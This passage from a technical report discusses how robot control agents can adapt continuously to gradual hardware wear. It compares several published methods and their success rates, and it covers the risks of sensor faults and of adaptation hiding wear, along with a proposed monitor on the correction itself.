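If wear is gradual and unavoidable, an agent that continuously adjusts to it may be more useful than one that keeps calling for help. In Lee and colleagues' method, the robot measures how far each executed movement differed from the command and subtracts that difference from the command to form a new training target. It then updates a small set of added weights while the original policy stays frozen. Average success on the two physical arms rose from 38–43% to 71–76%.

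In a simulated test where joint friction increased steadily during an episode, adaptation raised one policy's success rate from 54.1% to 60.5%. When the play in the gears increased instead, adaptation raised it only from 83.4% to 84.8%. With no added fault, the success rate fell slightly with adaptation, from 97.0% to 95.8%.

Sagar and Senanayake adjust the commands without changing the policy. A separate network reads motor temperature, current and voltage, and strengthens or weakens each command. This raised success on the hot arm to 17 of 20 trials in both conditions, a gain of two or three trials. The network leaves commands unchanged while the readings are normal, which makes it easier to tell when the system is compensating. In simulation, the adjustments sometimes reduced performance. For example, one policy's success under low voltage fell from 45% to 40%.

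Continuous updating also doesn't have to wait for an alarm. In *Trivium*, Chang (2026) tested an agent that records causes and effects across episodes, and changed the underlying causal structure during the run. The agent's beliefs recovered because it kept updating them, not because of the CUSUM detector that was supposed to trigger relearning. Those changes were not mechanical wear, so this is only indirect support.

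Adaptation is riskier when the sensor is at fault. Lee and colleagues' method measures the executed movement with the robot's own joint sensors. If a sensor began under-reporting motion by 5%, the method would learn to command more motion, and a healthy arm would overshoot. An independent camera could reveal the error, and Lee and colleagues list external motion measurements as future work. They also state that better task success does not guarantee safety.

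Retraining on data from the altered machine does not reliably restore an agent's performance. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), a policy fine-tuned on new data from robots with hardware shifts still underperformed on most tasks. Much of the research on adaptation concerns abrupt changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) names deteriorating warehouse robots and heating systems as reasons why agents need to adapt, but leaves continuous change to future work.

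Even successful adaptation can use up the reserve that protects the machine. In the engine example, adaptation would keep the flight normal until the command reached 100%, and a detector whose reference also adapted would detect no change. An adaptive agent therefore needs a monitor on the correction itself, with a frozen reference and a fixed limit. If that limit were a thrust command of 80%, the alarm would sound when the engine had lost a quarter of its strength, well before the reserve ran out at a 40% loss. Lee and colleagues' method already penalises the added weights for moving away from their starting values, to limit drift in the policy. The same distance could serve as a rough gauge of wear, but it would need calibration against machines with known wear.
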